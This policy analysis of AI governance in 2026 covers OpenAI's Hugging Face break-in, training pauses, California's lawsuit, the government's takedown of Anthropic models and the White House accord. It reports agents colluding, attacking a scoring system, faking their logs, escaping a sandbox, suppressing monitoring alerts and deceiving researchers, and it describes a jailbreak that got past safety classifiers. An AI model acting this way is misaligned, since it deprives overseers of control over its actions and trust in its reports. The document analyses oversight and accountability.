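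OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

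Agents had also faked parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. The faking was small in scale, but it is still a problem for anyone at the company or in government who wants to oversee AI by reading its logs.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigators could examine, and the scope excluded both OpenAI's response to the incident and the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings in May mostly because OpenAI admitted them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR's only payment was about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish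 not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting. Any auditor who needs an invitation will feel the same pressure, but a legal right of entry would greatly reduce it.

### Two pauses in training

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each run individually before restarting it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pauses to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It doesn't identify who made the decision.

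OpenAI described this as pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, still called the pause a positive sign. She argued that labs should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, either by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

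The White House learned about the delay to Astra from OpenAI, which informed the administration "voluntarily", an official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI then confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, added safeguards and released the model as GPT-6 Astra the same month.

The second pause came on September 25. OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and hours later it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the incidents. In one, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In the other, they found keys for retrieving data from the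 Department of Education, though they gathered only public information.

Those incidents may not have been the main reason for the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites an OpenAI incident report that linked the pause to a separate event on September 20. An internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses. According to TechSpot's headline, the kill switch also failed. If so, the evidence behind the decision was more serious than the first news reports suggested.

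OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The condition is sensible, but OpenAI was also the judge of whether it had met it. When asked about AI risks that week, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

Outsiders could check some of this because the agents left traces on someone else's computers. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of damage to its website or databases. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had reached non-public information. The public depends on OpenAI to report any escape that stays inside the company's own network.

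OpenAI has not always reported incidents quickly, even when its agents affected outsiders. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* covers an incident that OpenAI called similar to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI explained that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. A legislature could fix that by writing a standard with a reporting deadline.

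### One model withheld and the next released

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

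OpenAI had been expected to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, with a big improvement in handling tasks without human help. In internal testing, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The ability to work unsupervised for long periods makes a model more useful but also makes these faults more dangerous.

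OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of self-restraint than either pause. OpenAI paused training after its models had got past their controls, but its tests found the problem with Astra before any customer had the model. OpenAI also gave up a product that it could have sold within weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in the newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Under the company's own procedure, the chief executive or someone they designated could decide whether to release it. OpenAI says its stricter requirements have slowed its releases. By November it was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

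One model failed OpenAI's standard in September, and its successor passed in November. OpenAI may have fixed the faults, or commercial pressure may have made it more lenient. Someone outside the company would have to run the same tests on both models to find out. OpenAI took a step towards this on November 16, when it announced the first phase of its work with embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The evaluators can inform the public about a release, but OpenAI still decides whether to go ahead with it.

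### Pressure from employees

Some of the pressure on OpenAI's leaders came from their own staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to reconstruct a dispute that ended with Greg Brockman, the president, giving way. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post on the company's views about AI policy, so staff and leaders were already discussing the company's political position before the break-in.

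Employees have this influence because OpenAI can't build models without them, and rivals would gladly hire them. But they don't always push towards caution or support the people overseeing the company. In 2023 their revolt helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman. They also don't answer to the public, and those who worry most may leave. By August 2026 several people who had led OpenAI's safety work had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

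OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees in the autumn. In a subsequent letter to the company's oversight bodies, they denied leaking information to a news outlet about new AI designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Both maintained that their outside contacts were part of their jobs. Jasmine Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She wrote that she had asked for that access to be removed, and that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

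Whoever is right about the dismissals, the letter describes a weakness in voluntary audits. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the investigation while it was under way. An employee who helps an outside auditor under unclear rules takes a personal risk, and after three dismissals others may decide to share less. A law protecting employees' contact with auditors would help even if OpenAI had good reasons for these dismissals.

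The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Its writers feared that the company might use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI had not done so by mid-November, when METR was one of the four organisations it named.

### Anthropic's delays

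*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic also slowed down in 2026, pushing back its release schedule for frontier models and delaying pre-training of its next one by six weeks. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Delaying it slows the growth of capabilities earlier than withholding a finished model does. A finished model could still escape from a sandbox, and its developer may be tempted to use it internally.

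Dario Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delays in a November 30 essay that also proposed legislation. He presented the company's voluntary actions as evidence that it believed in those proposals. OpenAI paused after specific failures, which it described in detail. That makes its decisions easier to examine, though not necessarily better. If Anthropic slowed down before a serious failure, it did what a careful developer should do, but outsiders can't easily tell how much danger the six weeks averted, or whether the model would have been ready on time anyway.

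In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Some of his staff may be closer to that conclusion than he is. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many employees at both companies think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

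Anthropic's record also shows how easily a company can change a voluntary promise. Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, months before it chose to delay. It justified the change by pointing to what happens when one developer pauses for safety and others don't.

### Costly decisions and uncertain rivals

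OpenAI also complains that a lab loses ground if it pauses alone. On November 30 it published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, which proposes shared limits on AI capabilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, explains that if several labs followed the same rules, each could decide when to pause with a clearer idea of what the others had to do.

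OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do the same work with about 17 percent less computing power (1 − 1/1.2). The delay to OpenAI's largest training run may well have been a bigger disadvantage, but it is harder to measure.

Uncertainty about rivals could keep a lab training even if it would prefer that everyone paused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing is worth 2 points to a lab if its rival follows the same standard, because both avoid an accident that would damage the whole industry. If the rival carries on, the lab that pauses loses 6 points in customers and staff. A lab that sees a 60 percent chance of its rival following the standard expects to lose 1.2 points by pausing (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6), so it carries on. At 90 percent, it expects to gain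 1.2 points, so it pauses. The break-even point is 75 percent. Two labs that would both prefer a joint pause could therefore both keep training, because neither is confident enough that the other will follow the standard.

In this example, each lab only needs to know what the other is doing, so published safety measures and credible inspections might be enough, without a licence for every model. But a lab might prefer to carry on even when it knows its rival has paused, since that is the best time to overtake it. Information alone would then make matters worse, and the rule would need penalties. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of rival OpenAI has, so a shared rule should probably include both inspections and penalties.

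OpenAI's complaint is therefore a good argument for shared rules, though not necessarily for the ones OpenAI would write. Companies could agree on a standard, or a legislature could impose one. OpenAI would benefit from a rule that slowed its rivals after it had already paid for its own safeguards, which is a reason for someone else to decide the details.

The complaint also explains only part of what happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused without knowing what its rivals would do, though that uncertainty may have shortened the pauses. Competition may have discouraged OpenAI from running its monitor on every evaluation, but the monitor was already available, and the company chose not to use it on all of them.

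### California's lawsuit

In August, a group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The model behind the break-in was mainly an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes it as one that OpenAI had released. A law that covered only releases would therefore not have applied to it.

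California went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had agreed to OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company on September 30. On November 16 he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that they misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices.

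Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the two kinds of law involved, neither of which is specific to AI:

- California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.
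- Public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state's theory is that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

The deception claim is probably easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it told investigators. But that claim is about honesty, and a company that openly admitted to taking enormous risks would be harder to accuse of deception. The nuisance claim addresses the danger itself, but most of the harm so far fell on OpenAI and one other company, where agents accessed five customer datasets. The state has to persuade a judge that this amounts to a threat to the public.

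Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would total $400,000, far less than the $4 million to $15 million that experts told Fortune the computing power for OpenAI's own investigation probably cost. A penalty of that size would matter far less than the orders and the claim on profits. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled.

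OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other labs have the same problem, that is a good reason to regulate all of them, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own record.

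In a lawsuit, a court can compel a company to produce documents and testimony it would rather keep private. If California wins, a judge could order specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them, which none of the arrangements described so far allows. But a court can't undo the break-in, and its orders would bind OpenAI but not its rivals. Judges also can't act until someone brings a case. By the time this one ends, OpenAI may be training models very different from those in the complaint.

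The suit could also discourage openness, since Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may decide to publish less. But withholding information is also risky, because the suit includes an allegation about the undisclosed incidents. A legal duty to report would resolve this better than a lawsuit can, since companies would have to disclose incidents even when doing so was against their interest.

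### When a developer chooses not to stop

OpenAI's decisions are strong evidence that a commercial developer will sometimes give up a product for safety. The company found serious faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, admitted them and cancelled the launch, despite intense competition. The decisions are weaker evidence that a developer will act in time, because OpenAI missed signs of trouble in May and both pauses came after its models had broken out of their restrictions.

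A less cautious company could have released the model after seeing the same test results. Trump had ruled out a crackdown, and California sued four months after the break-in. Toner's phrase "enough time" has no fixed meaning if the company that wants to launch a product decides how much time is enough.

Counting announced pauses won't show how common such restraint is. If five developers see similar warning signs and only two stop, those two will probably explain why, but the three that carry on have no reason to mention the signs. The public would hear about two responsible decisions and might conclude that the industry was regulating itself well. To learn about the other three, someone outside the companies would need the right to see the warning signs.

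## The US government overrides Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was voluntary. A month before the Hugging Face break-in, the US government had forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, without asking Congress for new powers. Earlier that year, it had blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier after the company refused to let the armed forces use its AI for all lawful purposes. In both disputes, an elected president's administration overruled a company's unelected leaders.

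### The June takedown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for general use, so Anthropic gave it strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

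On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei. Anthropic would need a Commerce Department licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans at home could still use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality. The company switched off both models for everyone that evening.

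Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

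David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote on X that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior White House official told Politico the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort". Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further worry that Mythos had already reached someone in China.

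Anthropic disputed the danger on the day of the order, describing the vulnerabilities as minor and already known in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It later found that every other model it tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, switching off Fable removed little immediate danger, because an attacker could use another model that the order didn't cover.

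But a harmless jailbreak can still be a warning. The Amazon researchers got past a safeguard within days of the release, and the model behind Fable's safeguards had all of Mythos's abilities. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The important technical question was therefore how soon that might happen and whether Anthropic would notice in time. The government may have had good evidence on this, but outsiders couldn't tell because it had published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out.

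### An export law applied to a chatbot

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its technology will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had often used them to restrict chip sales to China.

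The department had never used one to control who could talk to an AI model. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but the model stays on a server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover remote access.

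The law professor Alan Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he explains that export law also covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and that some of a model's answers might count as such information. No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 after losing access to Fable. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

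Using an export law also made the order a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but export law deals with foreigners, so the order restricted access by nationality. It threatened to lock out some of the Anthropic researchers who might have helped fix the flaw. Two weeks passed before Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. A law written for AI could have let officials require a repair by a deadline, or restrict only the model's cybersecurity functions.

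### How the takedown ended

According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

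Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. DW reports that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the restrictions, cited commitments of this kind as the reason.

The order led Anthropic to fix a flaw that, by Sacks's account, it had refused to fix, and gave federal testers a much better view of its future models. But Anthropic's promises are voluntary, enforced mainly by the knowledge that the department could send another letter. Other companies had noticed this too. On June 26, Mayer Brown reports, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The government could now influence a release without writing a rule or issuing an order.

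### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the government could do with a model it was buying. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

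That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations in detail. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

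Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential to national security.

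Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as writing advertisements.

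In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws. It justified the designation with a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

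### Two courts reach different answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled provisionally for the company in March, and on August 27 she ruled for it on almost all of its claims. She found that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had penalised it without first giving it a chance to respond.

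Lin also rejected the claim that Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The law, section 3252, concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Section 3252 also did not let Hegseth control what contractors did outside their work on sensitive military systems. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, and she ruled against Anthropic on one separation-of-powers claim.

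The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that act or the Constitution (quoted in Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S.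 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The two rulings concern different laws, so they can both stand. But the judges seem to disagree about how closely a court should examine an official's claim that a supplier threatens national security. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model and found none. The majority in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion and largely left Hegseth to weigh the risks.

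On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

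### Should a company be able to bind an elected government?

Hegseth's main argument was about democratic control. He posted on February 27 that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

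The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. No government would want to call a supplier for permission during an attack. If every frontier developer insisted on the same limits, a few executives could block a policy that Congress had approved.

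In February, however, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them. Anthropic was declining to sell on the Pentagon's terms, which is a much smaller power than a veto over military operations. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, but not punishing Anthropic's other customers or forcing the company to supply something it considers unsafe.

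If Anthropic is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, then "all lawful uses" includes uses that Congress never considered. The officials who want to carry out the surveillance would then decide whether to do it. Congress could write limits that bind the Pentagon whichever vendor it picks, which would be more democratic than leaving them to either Amodei or Hegseth.

The case for overriding a company was stronger in June, because Fable was available to the public and an attack using it could have hurt outsiders. The problem in June was how the government overrode the company.

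### Thierer and Chilson's warning

Some of the sharpest criticism of the takedown came from opponents of AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, two think tanks, had warned against an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. Their *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, published in Out of Control, argued that the June order was worse. A drug company can at least read the FDA's rules and plan around them, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product used by millions of people because of a few officials' unpublished concerns.

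They predicted that companies would delay new models if the government kept using export controls in this way, since every model has vulnerabilities and nobody would know which ones might trigger an order. Anthropic similarly said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The prediction is plausible, and the other developer's limited launch on June 26 fits it, though one launch is weak evidence. A delay could also be good if the model really was dangerous, but unpredictable orders are a bad way to achieve this because a careful company can't find out what would satisfy the government.

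Thierer and Chilson accuse Anthropic of whipping up panic about AI. They suspect that the order may even have helped the company's strategy by setting a precedent for the licensing they oppose. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, a power that Anthropic later put into a draft bill. But he had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes. Like Anthropic, Thierer and Chilson want Congress to pass a law with clear standards and transparent procedures, but they want it to give the government less power.

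The administration's best reply is that it faced an emergency. If Fable could be turned into a cyberweapon, officials could not wait for months of hearings, and publishing the details might have taught attackers the technique. But a law could let officials act immediately and require them to publish their reasons within a week, leaving out the technique. The order could then expire after a month unless an independent panel renewed it. This process would have allowed the June order while making it much harder to use the same power as a punishment.

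There was reason to worry that a grudge motivated the order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This doesn't show that Lutnick acted out of spite, since Fable may have been the most capable model on the market with a known jailbreak. But without a published standard, outsiders may be unable to tell a safety decision from a grudge. The government's approach also looks inconsistent, because it ordered no pause after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

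### Elections, law and public reasons

Defenders of both interventions emphasise that the president was elected, but people usually want more than that from democratic control. They also want officials to act under laws passed by a legislature, and to explain themselves in public so that others can challenge the explanation.

| Government action in 2026 | Answerable to voters? | Under law? | Reasons in public? |
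|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Hegseth's orders, February 27 | Yes, through the president | No, according to the district court | Partly. Their posts gave political reasons but no evidence of sabotage |
| Designation under section 3252, March | Yes, through the president | No, according to the district court | Not at first. Anthropic saw the supporting documents only after it sued |
| Designation under the 2018 supply chain act, March | Yes, through the president | Yes, according to two of three appeals judges, with a rehearing request pending | Mainly through the court case |
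| Export order on Fable and Mythos, June | Yes, through the president | Uncertain, because no court ruled on it | Not in the order. Officials gave their side afterwards, on X and to reporters |

The officials were also less answerable to voters than the table makes them look. Hegseth and Lutnick are appointees, and an American voter who disliked the takedown would have to wait for an election and then weigh it against everything else the president had done. The foreigners named in the June order could not vote in that election.

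Amodei explained his refusal in public before the Pentagon's deadline, but voters cannot remove him. Lin is also unelected, but she acted under law and gave her reasons in a 59-page order. Members of Congress are elected, make law and debate in public, so Congress could have provided all three. It had passed the statutes the administration relied on, but none of them addressed when a government should take an AI model away from the public.

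## The White House accord and the industry's own standards body

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had not passed a law on when a company may train or release a frontier model. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning a private body to set safety standards.

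### From a proposed regulator to a signing ceremony

The plan for a standards body came first, and it originally included the government. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI lab DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). Within a week, the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with the industry's input, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026).

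Officials publicly opposed an "FDA for AI", but according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone. They had already improvised controls on Anthropic's models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

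In September, Amodei and other executives called for slower development. Trump threatened the frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. Around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) quietly opened an inquiry into the harm AI might do to consumers. The FTC enforces consumer protection law and shares responsibility for antitrust law with the Justice Department.

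The companies signed the accord at the White House on September 29. The next morning FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had attended the signing, revealed that the agency was investigating several of them. Days later Trump appointed Ferguson to the new Super Intelligence Force, a task force that manages the government's relationship with the companies.

Austin, who sets out this sequence, suspects that the administration was keeping the inquiry as a threat. The inquiry also has a more innocent explanation, since the FTC opened it weeks before the accord and signing a promise should not exempt a company from investigation. Ferguson's two jobs are harder to defend. He now investigates the companies and helps manage the government's dealings with them, so a company might reasonably wonder whether annoying the task force would hurt it in the investigation. An FTC official's comment that "we need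 to win this SI race absolutely" also suggests that the agency cares about more than protecting consumers.

### What the companies promised

Six companies signed the accord, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the participants in the White House meeting. Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI attended, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected both a coordinated slowdown and new regulation, so a text that required either would probably have lost their support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism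 and police yourselves."

The main commitment is to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models. They appear to be:

- internal controls, meaning the company's own monitoring and safety procedures
- internal audits, in which the company's staff check that those procedures work
- external audits by independent reviewers
- oversight by the company's board

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". The accord leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law later, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

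Public companies check their accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts and created a body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes no comparable criminal penalty or inspection body.

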